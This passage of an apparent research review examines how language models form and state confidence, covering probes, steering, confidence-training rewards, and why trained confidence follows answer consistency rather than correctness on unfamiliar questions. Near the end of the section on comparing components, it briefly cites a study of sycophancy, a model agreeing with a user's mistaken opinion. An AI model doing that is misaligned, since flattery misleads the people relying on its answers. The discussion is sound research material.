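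Finally, they blocked *attention*, which lets one position read from earlier ones. In a short prompt with ratings from 0 to 9, stopping the colon from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping it from reading the line break changed about 21%. Stopping the line break from reading the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came six to eight layers earlier. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the colon from reading the line break had no effect, possibly because the information could travel through the more than 100 instruction tokens between them.

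The line break also played a special role in Qwen 2.5 7B and on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping identified the same position, but disrupting the line break alone had little effect because the reasoning text also held the information.

This stored estimate contains more than answer probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. But the extra information may not be about correctness. The average log-probability of the answer tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the stated ratings at 0.71. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a similar gap in the hidden state just before the answer. Once that state was accounted for,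 stated confidence and token-based confidence no longer helped predict each other, yet the state separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. A model can therefore have a detailed internal confidence signal that only weakly predicts whether its answer is right.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied how the internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence are related. They fitted two linear probes to each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first probe predicted how often the model would answer correctly in 50 attempts, using hidden states from a prompt that only asked for an answer. The second predicted the model's stated confidence, using hidden states from a prompt that asked the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem.

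The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe predicted accuracy with a test R² of up to 0.55, and the other predicted stated confidence with a test R² of up to 0.85. The cosine similarity between their directions, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes its likely accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

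A low cosine alone is weak evidence for this. In a space with several thousand dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Perpendicular probes can also give similar readings. If one probe uses only feature *x*₁, the other uses only feature *x*₂, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8, then the probes' outputs also have a correlation of 0.8, even though their cosine is 0.

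Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests with ten directions for each quantity. Removing all ten accuracy directions left 96% to 99% of the confidence probe's R², so the two signals are mostly separate. They are still related, since the outputs of the best-matched combinations of accuracy and confidence directions reached a correlation of 0.40 in one layer and 0.23 to 0.36 in most others.

The relation between the two directions also depends on the prompt and on how the directions are found. When Miao and Ungar instead took the difference between average hidden states for high and low values, the cosine was +0.26 when they prompted the model only for a rating and −0.63 when they prompted it for both a rating and a solution. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect". The name is a little misleading, because they requested the rating first and read the hidden states at the end of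 the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

They then used the two signals to correct the stated number without training the model:

1. The accuracy probe predicts the model's chance of solving the problem, and a calibration step adjusts the prediction.
2. A curve fitted on other questions gives the steering strength that produces this number on average.
3. The model rates its confidence in a separate run while the researchers steer it at that strength, and they average 50 ratings.

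On MATH, a set of competition problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The steering directions also worked on other datasets and on instruction-tuned versions of the models. But the steering makes the model state the probe's estimate, and it could have made the model state a number from any other source. The result shows that the probe is informative and that the stated number is easy to control, but not whether training would connect the two inside the model.

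### Components that push confidence up

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce overconfidence. They took confident wrong answers from two 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models, replaced each answer in the conversation with the correct one, and asked the model to rate its confidence again. They kept the cases where this sharply lowered confidence, then traced which components accounted for the change in the model's preference for high ratings over low ones.

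A small set of components in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the preference for high numbers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference in the cases studied. In Qwen2.5-3B, nearly all the leading components were MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. In Llama-3.2-3B, two attention heads also mattered.

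These components seem to raise confidence in whatever the model itself answered, and they don't detect whether that answer is true. In Qwen, inserting the correct answer lowered the preference score by 8.50 on average, compared with 7.71 for a different but plausible wrong answer and 8.68 for an unrelated phrase. In other cases, inserting the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. Calibration training could therefore strengthen a part of the model that responds to correctness or weaken the parts that inflate confidence.

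Weakening the inflating parts can be enough for an excellent ECE, as the results for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA show:

| Intervention on ten components | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering away from overconfidence, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Replacing their outputs with fixed averages | 0.018 | 0.161 |

When the ten components are fixed at their averages, they give the same output for every question, so they can't contribute information about a particular answer. This had the best ECE of the interventions on the model but a worse Brier score than steering, which suggests that it removed some useful information. Zhao and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and converts its stated numbers using a formula with two fitted parameters. This gave an even lower ECE of 0.008, although the formula adds no information about correctness.

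### Training Llama-3-8B with the RLCR reward

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues compared a model's internals before and after calibration training. They trained Llama-3-8B by reinforcement learning to reason about a factual question, answer it, and state a confidence *p*. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one.

This looks different from the RLCR reward but is identical to it. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, write RLCR's reward as *a* − (*p* − *a*)², where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Substituting the two values gives

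a = 1: 1 − (p − 1)² = 1 − (p² − 2p + 1) = 2p − p²

a = 0: 0 − (p − 0)² = −p²

The best policy is therefore to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability, as in Damani and colleagues' work.

| Llama-3-8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.345 | 0.358 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.869 | 0.403 |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |

The ECE before training looks too low. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52, so Guo and colleagues must have computed the ECE on different answers or with a different formula. The ECE after training is not smaller than the corresponding gap.

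Stating the same confidence every time could have produced most of the improvement in the Brier score. Always stating 0.358, the share of answers that were right, would score 0.358 × 0.642 ≈ 0.230, which accounts for 0.274 of the 0.338 drop. The other 0.064 requires separating right answers from wrong ones, so training did more than lower every stated confidence. The correlation between stated confidence and the share of repeated attempts that were right also rose, from 0.18 to 0.52. The typical spread of confidence among responses to the same question halved, from 0.121 to 0.062. As with the probe-trained Qwen model, stated confidence seems to depend mostly on the question.

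Results are less consistent across the individual datasets, which have 500 questions each. The mean confidence here is calculated from the reported averages for right and wrong answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy after | Mean confidence after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 14.4% | 0.23 | 0.543 | 0.089 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.0% | 0.44 | 0.407 | 0.164 |
| HotpotQA | 35.6% | 0.38 | 0.459 | 0.085 |
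| Natural Questions | 48.2% | 0.50 | 0.367 | 0.033 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 0.48 | 0.242 | 0.211 |

On TriviaQA, ECE barely improved because training replaced overconfidence with underconfidence. The model was 20 percentage points more accurate there than on Natural Questions, yet its mean confidence was slightly lower. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it remained overconfident. When one pools the datasets, such errors can partly cancel. (The individual entries deserve some caution, since another comparison by Guo and colleagues gives the trained model an ECE of 0.036 on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA.)

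The trained model used only seven confidence values in a test of 500 questions. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in models they trained with RLCR on mathematics and code, where right and wrong answers often shared the same few numbers. The original model already showed this pattern, and training did not spread the values out. Fan and colleagues' own method reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of a written number, and its values covered the whole range. A hidden state may therefore distinguish between answers that have the same written confidence.

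### Comparing the two models from the inside

Guo and colleagues first compared the two models' next-token probabilities at each position of a response. If the models assign probabilities *P(t)* and *Q(t)* to token *t*, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t))

The divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are the same, was large at the digit of the stated confidence, small at a typical reasoning token, and close to zero at the label "Confidence:" before the number. Guo and colleagues conclude that training changed the number and left the reasoning largely unaffected.

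That conclusion holds per token but not for the response as a whole. If the digit has a divergence of 2 and each of 200 reasoning tokens has a divergence of 0.03, the reasoning contributes 6 in total, three times as much as the digit. In the measured totals, too, most of the divergence is in the reasoning. Small shifts can add up to different text. Guo and colleagues had another language model judge the reasoning behind wrong answers while ignoring the stated number. The share of errors with confident, assertive reasoning fell from 90.1% to 19.2% on MuSiQue and from 98.1% to 60.2% on Natural Questions, so the model was hedging more before it reached the confidence digit.

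Another tool, the *logit lens*, applies the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers to show which token the model would favor if it stopped there. Guo and colleagues grouped the possible digits into low, middle and high. The original model ended with most of its probability on high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, many wrong answers moved toward low digits in the late layers, and right answers became less extreme. The change therefore appears late in the network, but the logit lens is least reliable in early layers, whose states the model never sends straight to the output.

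To compare the hidden states themselves, Guo and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA). It checks whether two models arrange the same examples in a similar pattern. In its linear form, with hidden states *X* before training and *Y* after it, both shifted to have a mean of zero,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two patterns are the same up to rotation and overall scale. At the confidence digit, CKA stayed close to 1 from the first layer to the last. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model didn't need a new representation and that training sharpened one it already had.

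CKA can miss an important change that involves little of the total variance. Suppose a hidden state has two independent features, one with a variance of 99 and the other with a variance of 1. If training replaces the second feature with an unrelated one of the same variance, CKA is 99²/(99² + 1²) ≈ 0.9999. A value near 1 therefore rules out a large reorganization, but not the loss or replacement of a low-variance feature that matters for confidence.

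Guo and colleagues also tried patching. Replacing the hidden state at the confidence digit had almost no effect, while replacing states at random reasoning positions had a larger effect. They treat this as only suggestive because the intervention changes a single token's state. The result fits the findings from Gemma, where the model forms its estimate before it writes the number.

### A marker written during reasoning

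In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Llama to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and −2 without it. If the chance of being right is *P*, using the marker has an expected reward of 3.5P, and leaving it out has 5P − 2(1 − P) = 7P − 2. The marker pays when

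3.5P > 7P − 2, or P < 4/7 ≈ 0.57

This reward trains the model to give a yes-or-no warning with a threshold of about 57%, whereas the confidence reward trains it to state the probability itself. On 1,100 test questions, the marker appeared in about 73% of wrong responses and 41% of right ones.

Training the marker had a broader effect inside the model than training stated confidence. KL divergence was high at the marker and the tokens around it, and CKA fell steadily through the late layers. Both kinds of training changed the weights by similar amounts and in similar places, so the size of the update doesn't explain the difference. Guo and colleagues infer that training the marker required a new internal state, while training stated confidence only sharpened an existing one.

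A simpler possible explanation is that late layers prepare the next token. Both versions of the confidence model write a digit after the confidence label, but at a marker position, one model may be about to interrupt its sentence while the other is about to continue it. Late-layer states should therefore differ more at marker positions, even if both kinds of training draw on the same information. The marker model also went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which may have altered its late layers.

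The marker is a yes-or-no warning, so it also leaves out information in the hidden states about which flagged answers are wrong. Among responses that contained the marker, a probe on hidden states around its first appearance predicted which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.74 at layer 16. Both the marker and the stated number can still help decide when to look up evidence. When Guo and colleagues used each signal this way, the confidence model got 41.6% of answers exactly right and searched on 48% of questions, while the marker model got 40.9% right and searched on 61%.

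### A better report or a learned correction

Guo and colleagues' reading is plausible for Llama's stated confidence. Training may have taught the late layers to report information about correctness that the model already encoded. But their measurements also fit a less favorable reading, in which those layers learned a correction, such as lowering the usual number and lowering it further for question types that are often hard. Either change could act in the late layers, alter the confidence digit most, and leave CKA near 1.

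Their theoretical argument doesn't separate the two either. They approximate one training step by multiplying the probability of each response by e^(ηr), where *r* is its reward and η is the step size. With η = 1, the step multiplies the ratio of the probability of a wrong answer stated at 0.9 to that of a wrong answer stated at 0.2 by e^(−0.81 + 0.04) ≈ 0.46. But the reward depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer is right, so training reinforces a response that states 0.2 because the question resembles other hard questions exactly as much as one that states 0.2 because of evidence about that answer.

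The behavioral results are mixed on whether training does more than simply rescale the old numbers. The higher correlation with repeated success suggests that it does. Guo and colleagues also point out that temperature scaling, a standard way to adjust confidences afterwards, did much worse than training. But temperature scaling mostly pulls numbers toward 0.5 and can't turn 0.9 into 0.3. Platt scaling can also shift the numbers up or down, and on one half of the PopQA answers, Zhao and colleagues found that it reached an ECE of 0.008, compared with 0.302 for temperature scaling. The underconfidence on TriviaQA also looks more like an overcorrection than an accurate report. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a precedent, an earlier study in which fine-tuning changed the distribution of stated confidence without making it more sensitive to correctness.

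A simple model of the stated number makes the difference measurable:

stated confidence ≈ αA + βV + δT + γ

Here A is the information about correctness that a probe can read, V is the internal signal that determined the stated confidence before training, T is the question type, and γ is a constant. If training produced a better report, α should rise. If it produced a correction, γ or δ should change while α stays about the same.

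Measuring α requires an intervention, because A, V and T often vary together. Researchers could give both versions of the model the same questions, reasoning and answers, steer the hidden states along the accuracy direction by equal amounts, and compare how far the stated confidence moves. They could also swap hidden states between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, choosing pairs that had the same stated confidence before training. Each pair would then share a question type and have roughly the same old signal, so any change in stated confidence would come mainly from the information about correctness. Researchers would also need to compare the probe behind the accuracy direction with a classifier that uses only the question's wording, since Ghosh and colleagues found that a simple text classifier often matched their early-layer probes.

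Comparing individual components before and after training would show where any change in α comes from. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) made this comparison for a different behavior, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. It measured the effect of each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. The ten strongest late heads had almost the same average effect in both versions, at 0.117 and 0.118. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads before tuning. A similar study of confidence would compare the components that inflate it and those that respond to a correct answer. If the inflation weakened but the response to correctness did not strengthen, that would suggest a correction.

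Even a clear rise in α would not rule out masking, because the stated confidence could still leave out some of what the model encodes about correctness.

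## Which signal trained confidence follows on unfamiliar questions

A model that learns in training which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong may get little use from that knowledge on other kinds, where its confidence needs another basis. To look for that basis, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They then tested the models on topics absent from the training data (*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*).

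### Accuracy and consistency from the same probabilities

The models answered directly, without a chain of thought, so one next-token distribution contained everything the researchers needed. The prompt stops just before the option letter, and an option's probability is the total probability of all tokens that could stand for its letter. *Accuracy* on a question is the probability of the correct option. *Output consistency* measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favor. With *M* options and option probabilities pᵢ, the two quantities are

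accuracy = p(correct option)

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

*H* is the entropy of the distribution. Consistency runs from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when a single option has all the probability. Like sampled agreement, it describes how settled the model's answer is and requires no answer key. Some examples with four options show how it relates to accuracy:

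| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Correct option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | A | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | A | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | B | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The last two rows differ only in the answer key. When a model reliably picks the same wrong option, its accuracy is close to 0, but its consistency is as high as if that option were right. Such errors are rare in areas where the model is competent, so consistency approximates accuracy well only in those areas.

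### Training on some topics and testing on others

Yax and colleagues added small trainable matrices (LoRA adapters) and a linear readout of the final hidden state to each model. They trained both to minimize the squared gap between the readout and the original model's accuracy. Unlike training an ordinary probe, this changes the language model itself. The trained copy can no longer answer questions, so it predicts the accuracy of the model it came from, and it does so before there is any answer to assess.

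The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, the medical dataset MedMCQA, and a set of generated arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had four-option and ten-option versions, which made five datasets. The researchers held out whole categories for testing, for example ophthalmology, physiology and skin from MedMCQA. From the arithmetic set, they held out multiplication by a one-digit number. This category was much closer to its training data, because the models trained on one-digit addition and on multiplication by longer numbers.

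Before training, the confidence the models stated in text had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the held-out categories. After training, the readout's correlation was 0.73, with improvements for every model and dataset. But this comparison changes both the training and the method of obtaining confidence. A probe on the unchanged models would have been a fairer baseline, given how well such probes did on Qwen3-14B.

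The more interesting result is which quantity the trained confidence followed. For Qwen3.5-9B on the four-option datasets, the correlations were:

| Held-out questions | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| One-digit multiplication | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical topics, the model's confidence was about right for questions it reliably answers correctly, but far too high for many that it reliably answers incorrectly. Its confidence never fell below 0.25, the chance level, although its accuracy on many questions was close to 0.

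If consistency were the only usable signal, a squared-error loss would produce this pattern. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 on each of 100 questions, and that option is right on 80 of them. The correct option then has a probability of 0.97 on 80 questions and about 0.01 on the other 20, so the best single prediction is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.78. This is close to the average accuracy, but the 20 consistent errors get the same 0.78 as the 80 right answers. Where no option stands out, the best prediction is the chance level, which explains the floor at 0.25.

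The pattern held across most of the ten models. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence's correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than its correlation with consistency, while on arithmetic it was 0.27 higher.

### Familiarity matters more than subject

Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets to check whether accuracy is simply easier to predict in arithmetic. The last column is the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency, so a negative value means confidence followed consistency more closely.

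| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

Stated confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic only in models that had trained on arithmetic, and in those models it went back to tracking consistency on other subjects. So the subject alone doesn't explain the result.

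The researchers also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from each training set. They used text embeddings, which place similar texts close together, and averaged the distance to the 100 nearest training questions. As distance grew, confidence moved away from accuracy and toward consistency. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. This analysis compares the absolute gaps between confidence and each of the two signals, and those gaps depend on scale. An option with a probability of 0.70 can have a consistency of only 0.32, as in the table of examples, and a different formula for consistency would change the gaps. The correlations in the tests across datasets are less sensitive to scale, and they show the same pattern.

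### Consistency comes early, accuracy late

In all datasets, the correlation between confidence and consistency peaked early in training and then stayed roughly level. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence on the training questions later shifted toward accuracy until it matched almost perfectly, while confidence on the held-out topics continued to follow consistency. For this analysis, the researchers trained on MedMCQA for eight passes instead of one to see what happens when a model overfits. The late gains therefore came from learning the results of particular questions. Xi and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for why their model learned less from empirical-accuracy labels than from probe labels.

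The model computes its option probabilities at the end of the network, which makes consistency almost explicit there, and the readout might have been using it. So Yax and colleagues retrained all the models with the readout halfway through the network. The overall correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Confidence on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA still followed consistency just as closely (a difference of −0.13), but on arithmetic the advantage for accuracy nearly vanished (+0.02). The middle layers seem to contain information about how settled the answer will be, while accuracy tracking depends on something in the later layers.

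Yax and colleagues liken consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, in which a model reads out its own state, and accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching the model's results. Other experiments support the second comparison. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which MMLU answers were right, and neither model had an advantage in predicting its own. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to three models' hidden states for a question and found that another model's states often predicted a model's correctness as well as its own did. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, which makes it easier to predict one model's correctness from another's states. Where they differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5%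 on factual questions and none in mathematics.

It is less certain whether consistency tracking is first-person. Hard questions tend to produce scattered answers, and another model can also recognize a hard question, so confidence could track consistency just by tracking difficulty. To settle this, researchers would have to repeat Ashuach and colleagues' comparison with consistency as the quantity to predict.

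### Can a model detect its steady errors?

Earlier evidence makes steady errors look easier to detect from inside the model than Yax and colleagues suggest. They propose that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so these errors may be undetectable from the inside. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question and collected the errors that a model repeated every time. They then measured how well several signals separated right answers from these errors and from all other errors. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

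| Signal | Steady errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings across samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |

As expected, the spread across samples could not separate steady errors from right answers. The probes detected these errors less well than other errors but far better than chance, even when trained on a different dataset, so they must have used a signal other than agreement across samples.

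Two differences in design may explain why the models of Yax and colleagues made so little use of such information. The probes for steady errors read the hidden states after an answer, whereas Yax and colleagues asked for confidence before one. Those probes were also trained on data in which every error was steady, so they could not use consistency to tell errors from correct answers. In ordinary training data, predicting from consistency alone removes much of the loss, which leaves less pressure to learn anything subtler.

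Better models won't necessarily make the problem go away. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that larger Qwen and Llama models made fewer scattered errors but about as many steady ones. Reasoning seems to shift the balance too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gave Qwen3 models five benchmarks with their reasoning mode on and off, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* attempts are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer *a*, that chance is

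Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If six wrong attempts split four to two between two answers, the share of pairs that agree is (12 + 2)/30 ≈ 0.47. With reasoning on, the average share for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on competition mathematics and from 0.65 to 0.77 on hard science questions. It rose in all ten comparisons of the same weights with reasoning on and off. The models made fewer errors when they reasoned, but those errors were more alike. Yax and colleagues did not test reasoning, so it is unknown whether the trained confidence of reasoning models also follows consistency on unfamiliar questions. If it does, a larger share of their errors would get high confidence.

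### From a readout to stated confidence

These results come from a readout, and a confidence number that a model writes may behave differently. Even without confidence training, stated confidence reflects more than answer probability. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. Ratings on a scale of verbal labels predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 AUROC. For answer probability, the difference was only about 0.02. Stated confidence thus follows a model's commitment to its answer, which overlaps with consistency but is distinct from it.

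Steyvers and colleagues trained the stated confidence of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B and tested how far the training carried over. The models learned one or both of two tasks. In the rating task, the model answers a question and states its confidence as a number. In the comparison task, it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The rating labels were agreement scores converted into accuracy, and the comparison labels marked the question with the higher agreement.

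The models were trained on academic questions (MMLU-Pro), school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia. The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini then rated its answers in three new domains: common misconceptions, medicine and law. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Training | TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.58 / 0.33 |
| Rating only | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.20 |
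| Comparison only | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.27 |
| Both tasks | 0.76 / 0.13 | 0.79 / 0.15 | 0.66 / 0.15 |

Training on ratings helped the model rank its answers in all three domains, but training on comparisons did not improve its ratings. Training on ratings also did not make the model better at picking the question with higher agreement, and on average made it slightly worse. This is surprising, because both kinds of labels put questions in much the same order. If the model had learned to read a single internal estimate better, it should have improved at both tasks. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that it learned two separate routines. The estimate may also have improved, but the model learned to express it in only one format.

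Training on both tasks gave the best ratings in the new domains, except for the ECE on TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1-mini's average score for picking the question with higher agreement was 0.67 after training on comparisons alone and 0.73 after joint training. In Llama-3.1-70B, joint training improved the average ratings too, but the comparison score fell from 0.69 to 0.66. The jointly trained models learned from both sets of examples, so part of the gain may come from more data.

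The comparison task also separates agreement from correctness. After comparison training on GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini picked the question with higher agreement among its answers 75% of the time, up from 61%. When it would get only one of the two questions right, it picked that question 74% of the time, compared with 75% before training. Training made it better at recognizing where its answers agree, but not where they are right.

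### What a correction toward accuracy adds

Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini to state raw agreement, without converting it to accuracy. They tested each version on new questions from the dataset it had trained on.

| Dataset | AUROC, raw agreement | AUROC, corrected | ECE, raw agreement | ECE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
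| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The correction greatly reduced ECE and left AUROC about the same. Answers with the same agreement still get nearly the same label, so the labels can't separate a consistent error from an equally consistent correct answer. The model learns how accurate answers are at each level of agreement, which is specific to a particular dataset. On MMLU-Pro, for example, an agreement of 0.8 might correspond to an accuracy of only 0.35.

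ECE on TruthfulQA rose from 0.10 to 0.18 even as AUROC improved, possibly because the training datasets were harder. The researchers had removed many high-agreement questions from those datasets, and GPT-4.1-mini answered only about 20% to 50% of the remaining test questions correctly. It answered about 80% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, so confidence values learned on the harder sets would probably be too low there.

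### Good results close to the training data

Some confidence training carries over widely. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models on trivia to say in advance whether they know an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B said it knew the answer for about 23% of the questions it answered correctly and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the shares were 71% and 31%. The models also improved on other datasets, in other languages, and on fictional facts that the researchers had taught them separately. Memorizing how accurate they are on each topic can't easily explain the models' gain on fictional facts. The consistency of their answers can explain it, since a model should answer more consistently when it has learned a fact. The result therefore fits the account by Yax and colleagues, and it doesn't show that models can recognize,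 in new domains, errors they make consistently.

Transfer also depends on the training data. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) reports that confidence training on HotpotQA improved results on medical cases, while training on medical cases did not help on HotpotQA. RLCR was also less well calibrated (higher ECE) on datasets other than HotpotQA, but this does not show which signal its confidence followed there.

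On a benchmark close to the training data, a model's confidence can therefore match correctness, and be low even for steady errors, while the same model relies on consistency elsewhere. A random split of one dataset makes this especially likely because both halves contain questions on the same topics. Calibration on a more distant benchmark may not reveal the switch to consistency either. In the example with 100 settled answers, a confidence of 0.78 is calibrated if 80 of them are right. If only 50 are right, average accuracy is 0.49 and the same confidence is 0.29 too high. An evaluator would notice the problem only in the harder domain, although steady errors have the same confidence as right answers in both.

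## Correctness information that stated confidence still leaves out

Most of the probes so far read a model's hidden states before confidence training, so they can't show what the trained model omits from its stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues instead fitted probes after training to two models, one that forecasts news events and one that solves mathematics problems and states its confidence in each solution. The forecaster's stated confidence ranks answers as well as the probe does, but it is too high. In the mathematics model, the probe ranks answers better than the stated confidence does.

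### What the forecaster's reward probably scored

Eternis-Forecaster 8B answers open-ended questions about future events and gives a probability that its answer is right. The questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset built from about 248,000 news articles (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*). One language model wrote up to three questions per article, and another discarded unclear ones and removed hints, leaving 52,183 training questions. One question in this format is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Most prompts also include five related news articles.

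The meaning of the forecaster's overconfidence depends on its reward. If the reward scored only answers, nothing trained the stated probability, and the overconfidence shows little about confidence training. The evidence points the other way, but it is indirect. The prompt tells the model that a right answer with probability *p* earns −(1 − p)² and a wrong one earns −1 − p². Both cases fit one formula:

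1[correct] − (p − 1[correct])² − 1

This is the RLCR reward minus 1, so the best report is again the true probability. A prompt can describe a reward that training did not use, but Chandak and colleagues document a similar reward for OpenForecaster-8B, which has the same base model, questions and prompt. Their reward is the RLCR reward plus another point for a right answer, so if an answer has probability *p* of being right, the reward for an honest report averages p + p² instead of p². The extra point matters most on hard questions. At p = 0.05, the RLCR reward averages 0.0025, hardly more than the 0 for reporting zero confidence in an answer that is certain to be wrong, while the combined reward averages 0.0525. In their tests, the Brier-based reward alone reduced exploration on hard questions, and rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration.

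Eternis-Forecaster's training probably scored its stated probabilities, although it may have rewarded answers alone. Its overconfidence is not evidence that the reward ignored probabilities. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning tends to degrade forecasters' calibration in practice, even though a Brier reward favors the true probability in theory. However, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter forecaster, which reached an ECE of 0.042 after combining seven predictions per question.

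### Equal ranking on different scales

Sarfati and colleagues tested the forecaster on 302 questions with ten responses each. About 37% of the answers were right, while stated confidence averaged about 50%. Their main probe read layer 21 near the end of the reasoning. They also fitted probes to two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without training either model to forecast.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
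|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The forecaster's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. Answers stated at about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, the average loss from miscalibration is the squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy, which is 0.053 per answer for the first group and 0.096 for the second. If the forecaster was similarly overconfident during training, it would have scored better by stating lower confidence.

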